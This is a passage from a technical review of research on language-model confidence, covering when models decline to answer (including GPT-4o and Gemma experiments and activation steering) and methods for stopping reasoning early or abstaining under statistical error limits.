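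GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer. When it could decline, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and declined the remaining 56.6%. It declined more often where its token confidence had been low. If c is token confidence, the fitted curve is roughly

$$P(\text{decline})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(c-0.77)/0.20}}$$

GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at 77% confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues call its implicit threshold. The exact value is uncertain, since their coefficients for a curve with confidence alone put it nearer 56%. On the curve with the 77% threshold, GPT-4o shifts gradually from declining to answering. It declines 73% of the time at 57% confidence and still declines 27% of the time at 97%.

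Kumaran and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o was declining questions because they looked hard, with its confidence merely falling on the same ones. They added other predictors, including how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and the question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. But confidence alone was far from fully explaining when GPT-4o declined. It scored 0.106 on McFadden's pseudo-R², where 0 means no better than knowing the overall rate of declining and 1 means perfect prediction.

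### Changing the model's confidence

Activation steering adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to a model's hidden state while the model runs. Cox and colleagues used it to flip answers. The technique requires access to hidden states, so Kumaran and colleagues applied it to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

They built the vector from separate questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For each question, they computed a margin, the probability of Gemma's best answer minus the probability of declining. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt over 25 questions with high margins, then subtracted the same average for 25 questions with low margins. Adding this vector should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less so.

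Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the time. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Unlike Cox and colleagues, Kumaran and colleagues don't report a comparison with random vectors. But steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, which general damage to the model wouldn't explain.

Steering could have changed Gemma's confidence or its decision policy, meaning how much confidence it needs before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect came through each, and attributed 67.1% to confidence and 26.2% to the policy. A direct effect that neither accounts for was about 39% of the total. The three percentages sum to more than 100% because effects on a logistic scale don't simply add together.

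The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than every answer. The analysis measures confidence by the change in the gap between the probability of declining and that of the most probable answer. If steering had only made Gemma more likely to output "5", the label for declining, without changing how it compared the four answers, that gap would still have changed, and the analysis would have attributed the effect to confidence. The steering vector has a similar problem, because the margin used to derive it includes the probability of declining.

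One of the researchers ran a cleaner test in a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). Kumaran built a confidence vector for the newer Gemma 4 31B by contrasting its hidden states for 100 answers with high stated confidence and 100 with low. The hidden states came from a phase in which Gemma had no option to decline, so the probability of declining couldn't enter the vector. Kumaran then removed the part of the vector that overlapped with token confidence. Steering Gemma towards low confidence with the remaining vector still made it decline more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it declined only about 15% of the time to begin with. The test used 200 questions and one model, but it makes the causal claim much more believable than the mediation percentages do.

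### Telling the model which threshold to use

In the phase with instructed thresholds, the model's instructions were to rate its chance of being right from 0 to 100, without writing the number down, and to answer only if the rating was above the threshold. None of the models had special training for this. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose and less often when its token confidence was high, and the two effects were similar in size.

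It did not follow the instruction exactly, though. If it had, the threshold at which it switched from answering to declining would have equalled its confidence. The fitted switching point, in percent, was instead

$$T_{50}=1.80\,c-97.6$$

When GPT-4o was 80% confident in an answer, it was as likely to decline as to answer, even though the prompt permitted any answer with confidence above 46%. At 60% confidence, it was equally likely to do either when the prompt's threshold was about 10%.

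At 80% confidence, the switching point, meaning the threshold at which a model was equally likely to answer or decline, was about 54% for Gemma 3 27B, 67% for Qwen 80B and 76% for DeepSeek 671B. DeepSeek followed the instruction most closely on average, but it also switched most gradually. Raising the threshold 39 points above its switching point increased its chance of declining only from 50% to 73%. All these figures assume that the model's private rating of its confidence equals its token confidence, which nobody can check because the model never writes the rating.

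For every ten-point increase in the confidence threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1.1 points. If a user asks it to answer only when it is 90% sure, its answers will probably not be right 90% of the time.

### What stated confidence tracks

Stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Its AUROC on the test questions ranged from 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token confidence. But stated confidence helped predict when each model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. For GPT-4o, adding stated confidence raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215, with controls for difficulty and wording in both regressions.

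Kumaran tested whether eight models use their own confidence when they decide to decline. Each model answered a question, stated its confidence, and then decided in a separate request whether to show the answer to a user. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token confidence predicted both about equally well.

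Even if stated confidence reflected only evidence about the answer, it would predict declining better than correctness in a model that declines whenever its stated confidence is low. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without reasoning and removed from their stated confidence everything it shared with token confidence. The remainder still predicted declining, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

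Stated confidence seems to partly measure how likely the model is to give its answer rather than withhold it. Filtering by stated confidence will therefore tend to remove answers that the model would have withheld anyway, including many correct ones.

Whether a model will stand by its answer is also harder to predict before it answers than after. In Gemma 4, a probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the AUROC for the decision was 0.68. A system designed to skip generation would have to rely on this weaker, earlier signal.

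### How well the models chose what to decline

A model can use its confidence to decide when to decline, but use it poorly. GPT-4o declined more than half the questions, yet its accuracy on those it answered was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.746 for its token confidence on the 1,000 test questions. The gain looks tiny for the AUROC of 0.90 they report on the separate questions they used for calibration, and they don't explain why the test figure is lower.

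They also don't report what a plain cut-off on token confidence would achieve if it answered the same share of questions, 43.4%. The AUROC allows an estimate. If the confidences of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, keeping the most confident 43.4% would give a selective accuracy of about 82%. Without that assumption, it would still be at least about 77%, provided that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. GPT-4o gave 134 wrong answers, and the cut-off would have given about 78 under the bell-curve assumption.

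The last column of the table applies the same bell-curve estimate to the other models.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Share declined | Selective accuracy | Estimate for a cut-off at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 86% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 78% |

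(Selective accuracy here follows from the shares of right and wrong responses. The paper's supplement gives higher values for Gemma and Qwen, 60.5% and 73.1%, which don't match those shares.)

In every case the cut-off does better than the model's own decisions. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the prompt that offered the fifth option also changed some of their answers. GPT-4o's original choice remained its most probable answer on 82% of the questions. But the gap for GPT-4o is large, and the earlier results suggest two reasons for it. GPT-4o switches from declining to answering so gradually that it declines many questions even when it is nearly sure of the answer. Its decisions also follow whatever produces its stated confidence, and stated confidence hardly tracks correctness.

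Steering did not help Gemma choose which questions to answer either. Moving from the strongest steering toward high confidence to the strongest toward low confidence cut the share of questions it answered from 93% to 33.5%, but raised its accuracy on the questions it answered only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

### How much depends on the prompt and the model

When models were allowed to decline, the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer. A model may therefore have declined because it concluded that all four options were wrong, not because it doubted its best guess. The 77% threshold applies to GPT-4o with this warning, and a different prompt could change it substantially.

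Kumaran's follow-up repeated the behavioural tests on the non-reasoning models using a neutral prompt that omitted the warning. The models declined less often, but they still declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones, and stated confidence still predicted declining better than correctness did. The warning seems to have had more effect on how often the models declined than on what their decisions depended on.

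Gemma 3's behaviour under instructed thresholds depended heavily on wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one that produced the highest rate. Some wordings can therefore get Gemma to respond to a threshold, but an untested prompt may not.

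They also tested Llama 3.1 70B, which declined only 4% of the time when it was free to, and left it out of the analysis. This was reasonable, since so few declines left almost nothing to analyse, but it means the finding "in all four models" covers only models that decline fairly often. A model like Llama may have a usable confidence signal and almost never act on it, in which case an external cut-off would be the only way to benefit from the signal.

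The experiment also provides little evidence about saving computation, because the models answered without reasoning first, so declining took about as many tokens as answering. Kumaran's follow-up included four reasoning models, among them Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and stated confidence predicted declining better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. But each model had finished its reasoning trace before it decided, so declining could not save those tokens, and the follow-up did not test whether reasoning models use their confidence to give up partway. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models are bad at related judgements, such as when to persist with a problem and when to move on.

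### The case for and against calling it metacognition

Kumaran and colleagues describe their results as consistent with metacognitive control. In their account, the model forms an internal sense of confidence and compares it with a threshold. Steering mainly changes the confidence, instructions mainly change the threshold, and either one changes how often the model declines. They also point out that stated confidence comes from a separate pass in which the model evaluates its earlier answer. Liu and colleagues answer a common objection to the term "metacognition" by noting that it does not require consciousness or even introspection. On this functional view, a system only has to assess its own performance and act on the assessment.

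A sceptic can explain much of the same behaviour more simply, without assuming that the model assesses itself. Declining was option 5 on the list Gemma was given. The same probabilities that determine whether it picks Pauling or Sugeno also determine whether it picks "5", which becomes more likely when no name has strong support. Liu and colleagues report the related view that apparent metacognition is a by-product of imitating behaviour in the training data. They conclude that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition, citing systematic overconfidence and fragile introspection, and they warn against applying the term to simple reflection.

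The disagreement is about whether the decision to decline draws on a judgement about the answer that is separate from the evidence for it. Stated confidence helps predict declining even when token confidence is taken into account, and hidden states in Gemma 3 contain information about the decision that neither measure captures. Kumaran and colleagues don't know what this information is. The decision therefore seems to depend on more than the strength of the best option, which the simple explanation has trouble accounting for.

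But psychologists judge monitoring by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and the separate part of stated confidence does not do this. One of their measures, the M-ratio, equals 1 when confidence reflects all the information behind the answer. Liu and colleagues cite values of about 0.62 to 0.92 for stated confidence and 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities, though from different models. The evidence for control is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for accurate monitoring comes mostly from token probabilities, which require the least self-assessment to explain.

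## Stopping reasoning under a chosen limit on errors

Reasoning models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured how early this happens by interrupting the reasoning trace after every sentence. Each time, they added the marker that ends the model's reasoning and the opening of an answer, then recorded how the model completed it. This gives a series of trial answers, starting with the one the model would give without any reasoning.

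Trial answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back, so the researchers also counted only the changes that lasted. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote 760 more tokens after the last change. The averages hide large differences between the tasks:

| Task | Questions on which the answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of the trace |
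|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67% | 867 | 43% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 24% | 1,193 | 52% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 107 | 45% |
| Choosing a tool | 99% | 856 | 57% |

The answer changed on about three in four mathematics questions. Removing the whole trace reduced accuracy in mathematics by 60 points, which means much of the reasoning helped the model reach correct answers.

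A model can also settle on a wrong answer early. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, only 5.2% of answers were correct, yet the answer never changed on 49% of the questions, and 67% of the tokens came after the last change. Stopping at the last change would return the same wrong answers, so a stopping rule for hard questions also needs a way to abstain.

Datta and colleagues trained a probe to find when a model's answer has settled by predicting, at each sentence, whether the current answer would match the final one. On the mathematics questions, stopping early with a probe trained on all four tasks could cut 25% of the tokens while lowering accuracy by 1.3 points. Cutting 52% with the same probe lowered accuracy by 19 points.

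*Reasoning Theater* compares a probe with a second language model that reads the partial trace and identifies which answer, if any, the text has reached. On MMLU-Redux, which tests general knowledge, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from the start, long before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved together. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% at the first step and never fell below that.

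*Reasoning Theater* reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's abstract gives a saving of up to 80%, presumably with a lower threshold. On GPQA-Diamond, the same 95% threshold saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B, the savings were 61% on MMLU-Redux, with 95% of the accuracy kept, and 26% on GPQA-Diamond, with 98% kept.

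High confidence partway through the reasoning can still be premature. On one question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in option B after the model had gone through every option. At step 38, the reasoning text identified the language as Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to option C. Stopping at 90% confidence would therefore have returned B.

### Signals that a trace can stop

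DEER, a method from 2025, needs only token probabilities, unlike a probe. According to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), DEER pauses where the reasoning changes direction, gets a trial answer from the model, and averages the probabilities of that answer's tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold, the model stops reasoning and answers.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that this confidence is too high on Qwen3 models. DEER therefore also requires the model to produce its own end-of-thinking marker after the trial answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a version using only this marker was more accurate than one using only the confidence. The marker seems to provide information that the answer's probability does not.

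Generating a trial answer at every pause also takes tokens. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, look at just one token instead. Their method temporarily adds the end-of-thinking marker and computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.20 if one has a 95% chance and the other 5%. The check takes about as much computation as generating one extra token.

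EAT stops the reasoning when the entropy levels off. It keeps a running average of the entropy and of its squared distance from that average, giving recent paragraphs more weight, and stops once the average squared distance falls below a threshold. This saved 12–22% of tokens on MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, without reducing accuracy. A small model can also compute the entropy from a larger model's text, so the method works on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter model in this way to determine when to stop Claude 3.7. However, entropy can level off at a high value, so EAT can also stop a model that remains unsure.

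A system can instead check whether successive trial answers agree. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) describes Dynasor, software that serves many requests at once and uses this kind of signal to adjust each request's token budget as its certainty changes, or to end the request early. Relying on agreement can stop a model too soon, because it may repeat the same wrong answer several times before it finds the right one.

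*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) uses a probe to estimate whether the current trial answer is correct. The probe was well calibrated, yet the models kept rechecking answers that it had already rated as very likely correct. This is the gap between monitoring and control described in the previous section, and an external stopping rule closes it by ending the reasoning for the model.

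All these rules stop reasoning when the model seems ready to answer, so they don't help much when it never becomes confident. Those cases account for many of the tokens generated. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, found that correct traces by Qwen3-4B on AIME problems averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. Confidence also tended to rise late in incorrect traces, so confidence early in a trace distinguished correct from incorrect traces better than the latest value did.

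Their method, CoDE-Stop, stops when the confidence of a trial answer is high or when too many signs of trouble have accumulated. If c_i is the confidence at pause i, the pause counts as a bad sign when

$$2c_i-c_{i-1}<0.55$$

The left side is the current confidence plus its latest change. A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 gives 0.50 and counts, but a steady 0.65 does not. CoDE-Stop adds up the bad signs and gives early ones more weight, then stops when the total reaches a limit. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B over AIME, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The token counts include the trial answers:

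| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 78.4% | 8,344 |
| DEER | 77.4% | 6,294 |
| EAT | 73.6% | 6,777 |
| Stopping when trial answers agree | 51.1% | 3,191 |
| CoDE-Stop | 76.9% | 5,960 |

Hosseini and colleagues report that CoDE-Stop reduces tokens by 25–50%, averaging the percentages for the four tests. The reduction is 19–43%, depending on the model, when all tokens are counted together, including those in trial answers. CoDE-Stop has only a small advantage over DEER here, using 5% fewer tokens with half a point less accuracy. Accuracy can also fall much more than the averages suggest. On GPQA-Diamond, CoDE-Stop reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 65.2% to 54.2%. EAT lost almost five points, although its own paper reports no loss, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the threshold and the test.

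Training can combine several of these signals. *ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on how the trial answers and their probabilities change over a trace, and trained the model to propose stopping points for the classifier to confirm. Average length fell from 4,799 to 1,290 tokens and accuracy from 74.9% to 74.2%. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) left the reasoning model unchanged and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter controller to read the trace at paragraph breaks. The controller can let the model continue or instruct it to be brief, skip ahead or conclude. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy rose by 4.7 points and length fell by 53%. However, the controller's training counts only the reasoning model's tokens, not the computation the controller uses to read the trace at every pause.

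### Two thresholds, one for answering and one for giving up

None of the methods above lets a user choose an error rate. The same threshold, such as 0.9, can produce very different error rates depending on the signal, the model and the task. In *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), the user chooses a limit on errors, and the method computes the thresholds from questions with known answers. It works with any of these signals, including DEER's confidence, EAT, a probe or the number of tokens written.

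The upper threshold works like DEER's. When confidence reaches it, the model stops and answers. The lower threshold ends traces that are getting nowhere, and the system abstains. A fixed lower threshold would catch only a trace whose confidence is low to begin with or falls, so Wang and colleagues make it rise as the model writes:

$$\lambda_-(\omega)=l+\frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega-mB)}}$$

Here ω is the number of tokens so far and B is the budget. The threshold climbs from about l to about u, c sets how steeply it climbs, and m sets the point in the budget at which it is halfway up. To keep writing, the model has to become more confident on this schedule. (A value-based rule would estimate directly whether more tokens are worth their cost.)

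The method uses four losses. Two measure errors, and the user sets limits on them. The other two measure waste, and the method uses them to choose among the thresholds that meet those limits. In the table, a checkpoint is a point where the system reads the signal.

| Loss | Applies when the trace ends at | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | the upper threshold | 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right |
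| Quitting too soon | the lower threshold | share of checkpoints, from this one to the end of the budget, at which the trial answer is right |
| Answering late | the upper threshold | checkpoints since the first right answer, divided by all checkpoints in the budget |
| Quitting late | the lower threshold | checkpoints so far with a wrong answer, divided by all checkpoints in the budget |

This example uses two invented questions, a budget of 10,000 tokens and a checkpoint every 1,000 tokens. The upper threshold is 0.90, and the lower threshold uses l = 0, u = 0.90, m = 0.5 and c = 0.001.

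| Tokens | Lower threshold | Confidence, solvable question | Confidence, unsolvable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4,000 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.93 (answers) | 0.50 |
| 6,000 | 0.66 | | 0.48 (abstains) |

On the solvable question, the trial answer is right from 4,000 tokens onward, and the model stops at 5,000. The wrong-answer loss is 0. The loss for answering late is 0.1, because the model used one of its ten checkpoints after the answer was already right.

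On the unsolvable question, the model's confidence hovers between 0.30 and 0.50. The upper threshold would let the model write all 10,000 tokens, and a fixed lower threshold of 0.25 would never stop it. The rising threshold stops the model at 6,000 tokens, when it rises above the model's confidence. The loss for stopping too early is 0 because the model would never have found the answer, and the loss for stopping late is 0.6 because the trial answer was wrong at six of the ten checkpoints.

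Suppose the model would have reached the right answer to the second question at 8,000 tokens and kept it. Five checkpoints remain, counting the one at 6,000, and the answer would be right at three of them, so the loss for stopping too soon is 0.6. If the model would have reached the right answer only at 10,000 tokens, the loss is 0.2, although the user misses a right answer in both cases. A limit on this loss therefore allows more missed answers than it appears to. If every such mistake had a loss of 0.2, a 5% limit would let the system miss right answers on 25% of all questions.

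### From an error limit to a threshold

To set the upper threshold, Wang and colleagues run the model to its full budget on n validation questions with known answers and record the signal and trial answer at each checkpoint. They can then work out where any threshold would have stopped each trace. The procedure is:

1. For each candidate threshold, average the wrong-answer loss over the validation questions.
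2. Add a correction for the chance that these questions were unusually easy.
3. Keep the thresholds for which the total is within the user's limit, ε.
4. Of those, choose the one with the smallest average loss for answering late.

The correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of n values between 0 and 1 is likely to fall from its true mean. If R̂ is the average loss in validation, a threshold passes when

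$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\varepsilon$$

For a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the user sets the error limit ε to 10% and δ to 0.1. With 200 validation questions, the correction is 7.6 points, so a threshold may produce at most 4 wrong answers, compared with 20 without the correction. With 2,000 questions, the correction shrinks to 2.4 points, and the threshold may produce up to 152 wrong answers.

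With a small validation set, Hoeffding's correction can make a strict limit impossible to meet. At δ = 0.1, the correction for 50 questions is 15 points, so no threshold can meet a 10% limit, even one that makes no mistakes in validation. Meeting a 5% limit takes at least 461 questions with no mistakes. The correction is larger than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality allows for any loss between 0 and 1, while the wrong-answer loss is always 0 or 1. An exact binomial test would accept one mistake in 50 at the 10% limit.

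Wang and colleagues fix the upper threshold, then repeat the procedure for the lower one, using the losses for quitting too soon and quitting late. The user can set a different limit for each type of error.

### Tests on mathematics and science

Wang and colleagues tested four open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which also accepts images. They used 1,011 AIME problems from 1983 to 2025, 1,189 other mathematics problems, the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and 304 problems with pictures.

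A test of whether the limit holds used Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. In each of 40 runs, 50 randomly drawn problems were used to set the thresholds, and the rest were used to measure the error. Without the correction, the average error was within the limit, but many individual runs exceeded it. The loss for stopping too early exceeded its limit more often, because the lower threshold's curve has more settings that can fit chance patterns in the 50 problems. With the correction, errors on the test problems stayed below the limit.

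This result supports the correction, but little follows from it about a limit such as 5%. If δ was 0.1, no threshold could pass at a limit below 15%. Even with δ = 0.5, which guarantees the limit with only 50% probability, the correction adds 8 percentage points for 50 problems, already more than 5%.

Trying several signals and keeping the most efficient one at each limit also saved tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the most efficient signal was nearly always the probe, which was trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. Those problems appear to overlap heavily with the test problems, so the probe's results may be better than they would be on new problems.

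The value of the lower threshold depends on how many questions the model can't solve. Wang and colleagues pooled AIME and GPQA-Diamond and labelled each question by whether Qwen3-8B solved it with the full budget. They then built sets with solvable-to-unsolvable ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3, and counted abstentions as wrong.

On the set of mostly solvable questions, the upper threshold alone gave most of the token savings. It saved little on the other two sets, because the confidence of many traces never reached the threshold and they ran to the end of the budget. Adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with clearly fewer tokens. Reasoning stopped at the upper threshold for most solvable questions and at the lower threshold for most unsolvable ones.

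If every question followed one of the two invented traces, solvable questions would end at 5,000 tokens, and the lower threshold would stop unsolvable ones at 6,000 instead of 10,000. With three quarters of the questions solvable, the lower threshold would cut the average from 6,250 to 5,250 tokens, or by 16%. With only one quarter solvable, it would cut the average from 8,750 to 5,750, or by 34%.

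### Where the guarantee depends on assumptions

Like conformal risk control, the method assumes that risk is monotonic. The search can then start from the safest setting, move towards riskier ones and stop at the first that fails, without correcting for the number of settings tested. A higher upper threshold usually means fewer wrong answers, but a model sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one as it continues reasoning. In those cases, a higher threshold adds an error.

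The assumption of monotonic risk is harder to defend for the lower threshold. Raising c makes the curve steeper, which lowers the threshold before the curve's midpoint and raises it afterwards. In the example above, halving c would raise the threshold at 3,000 tokens from 0.11 to 0.24 and lower it at 7,000 from 0.79 to 0.66. Changing c therefore allows some traces to continue that would have been stopped and stops others that would have continued, so the risk could rise or fall. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that checking monotonic risk rigorously requires large samples, where the correction matters least.

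Choosing among several signals requires a larger correction even if the risk is monotonic, because each additional signal is another chance for one to pass by luck. Wang and colleagues describe the standard remedy of dividing δ by the number of candidates, but their experiments use the simple version without this division. With 100 candidates and 50 validation questions, dividing δ would increase the correction from 15 points to 26.

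Setting the thresholds one after the other is also somewhat less rigorous, because the lower threshold changes which questions reach the upper one. Suppose the upper threshold alone would give 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If adding the lower threshold removes 27 of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, the error rate among visible answers rises from 10% to 12.5%. Wang and colleagues expect this only if the lower threshold fails badly, for example when the test questions differ greatly from the validation questions.

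The limit on wrong answers doesn't reflect this because it applies across all questions, including those the system declines, as conformal limits do. By that measure, the change is an improvement because wrong answers fall from 10 to 9.

A mismatch in length between validation and test traces is a more practical concern. When validation traces were shorter, the lower threshold exceeded its limit on quitting too soon. Its schedule is based on a certain pace, so a model that needs 12,000 tokens for a harder problem may look stuck at 6,000. The upper threshold was more reliable, except when the signal was the number of tokens. The corrected thresholds stayed within the limit when validation and test questions came from different sets, AIME and GPQA-Diamond. The theory doesn't guarantee this, and the correction may have been large enough to offset the difference.

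All the tests use mathematics and science questions with a short final answer. Wang and colleagues say this is because the signals don't yet work on tasks with less structured output. A system can generate a trial answer to an AIME problem after any paragraph of reasoning, but it is unclear what a trial answer to a request for legal advice would be, or when two such answers would count as the same.

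### Stopping when the answer is stable

*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method with a statistical guarantee. It trains a probe to predict whether the current trial answer matches the one the model would give at the end of its budget. The method does not need an answer key because each label comes from comparing two of the model's own answers.

In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when the 1994th term of a sequence is divided by 1,000. It first reached the right answer, 63, at step 38 of 48, and the probe estimated a 72% chance that this answer would last. The model then began to recheck, and the estimate fell to 48% at step 40. When the model reached 63 again at step 41, the estimate rose to 99%. With a threshold of 90%, the model would have stopped there and skipped the last seven steps.

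Wu and colleagues set the threshold with Learn then Test, which starts from a strict threshold and tests whether the calibration data rule out an error rate above the limit. If they do, the method tries a looser threshold, and it stops at the first one that fails. The test uses the binomial distribution, which allows more mismatches than Hoeffding's inequality on the same data. For a 10% limit and δ = 0.1, 450 calibration questions would allow about 36 mismatches, compared with 22 under Hoeffding.

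They used s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions, with 500 for training the probes, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. Across three models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, the method removed up to 60% of the reasoning tokens without reducing accuracy, though 50 questions is a small test. On AIME, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, which the probes had not trained on, the saving was at most 20%. On MATH-500 the method did no better than cutting every trace at the same length. (When measuring accuracy, the researchers also cut short answers to 200 characters, because the models could otherwise resume reasoning after the forced stop.)

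They also trained a probe to predict whether the trial answer was correct. Training on the answer key gave this probe more information, but it was overconfident and generalised worse. One reason is that the model never reaches the right answer on some questions. It does eventually settle on a stable answer to most questions, so the stability probe has something to detect even when that answer is wrong.

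For the same reason, the stability probe shortened failed attempts more than successful ones on GPQA-Diamond. It saves tokens on unsolvable questions without a second threshold, but it can't distinguish a stable right answer from a stable wrong one, and it returns both. This is Wang and colleagues' main objection to stopping once the answer is stable. Their lower threshold lets the system abstain, but setting it requires questions with known answers. Wu and colleagues' method could be calibrated on users' own questions, but it would guarantee only that stopping early rarely changes the model's answer.

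## Quitting when the estimated chance of success falls too low

The rising lower threshold in *Conformal Thinking* ends a trace when its confidence falls behind a schedule that someone has to choose. A more direct approach is to estimate the chance that the trace will end in a right answer, and to quit when that chance is worth less than the fallback. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory of this rule and tests it on two small models.

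### Abstention as a move with its own reward

Davidov and colleagues treat text generation as a series of choices. At each step the model normally picks a token, and they add the option to abstain, which ends the text. A finished answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Abstaining earns a fixed reward r, between 0 and 1, set to the value of the fallback. For example, if the fallback is a stronger model that solves 30% of the questions it receives, r is 0.3, ignoring the cost of running that model.

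The value of a partial text is the reward to expect if the model carries on from there. If x is the question and y₁ to y_t are the tokens so far, the value is

$$V(x,y_{1:t})=1\cdot P(\text{right}\mid x,y_{1:t})+0\cdot P(\text{wrong}\mid x,y_{1:t})=P(\text{right}\mid x,y_{1:t})$$

With right-or-wrong rewards, then, the value is simply the probability that the finished answer will be correct. The system quits as soon as V falls below r. (The theory also allows a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which developers use in training. Davidov and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments.)

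In their conference slides, Davidov and colleagues give the example of a model that has to halve 24 and has written "To halve 24: 24". The next token is "÷" with probability 0.82, which leads to a value of 0.95, or "×" with probability 0.18, which leads to a value of 0.27. The value before that token is the weighted average, 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.27 = 0.83. If r is 0.3 and the model writes "×", the value falls below r and the system quits before the model writes the wrong answer, 48.

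The reward r is the value of the fallback on a scale where a wrong answer is 0 and a right answer is 1, so r must be higher if wrong answers do harm. For example, *TIAR* (2026) analyses a training scheme in which a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. No answer is halfway between the other two, so r is 0.5 even if the fallback does nothing. Here r is the same as t in the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues.

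The value differs from the chance that the model's current trial answer is right. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) calls the chance of being right at the end the verdict, and the chance of being right if the model answered now the commitment. Suppose the commitment is 0.8, the verdict is 0.6 and r is 0.3. Continuing would lower the model's chance of being right, so it would do best to answer at once. But the quitting rule uses only the verdict, so it lets the model continue.

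### What the theorems prove

The main theorem is that quitting by this rule never lowers the expected reward, provided the values are exact. Let J(π) be the expected reward of a model π that always finishes, and J(a) the expected reward of the same model with the quitting rule. Then

$$J(a)\ge J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(a)\ge r$$

The proof works backwards from the last token. At every point, the rule either changes nothing or replaces a continuation of value V with a larger reward r. The gain is positive whenever the model can reach a text with a value below r.

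A simpler system checks the value once, at a fixed position k, and otherwise lets the model finish. Let J(f_k) be its expected reward, V_k the value at that check, and τ the position at which the quitting rule first quits. Then

$$J(a)\ge J(f_k)-E\big[\mathbf 1\{\tau<k\}\,\max(V_k-r,\,0)\big]$$

The subtracted term covers traces that the rule stops before position k but whose values would have risen back above r by then. This term is zero if the fixed check comes before the first token, so the rule is always at least as good as a prompt-only check. It is also zero if low values never recover. Otherwise, the fixed check can do better than the rule.

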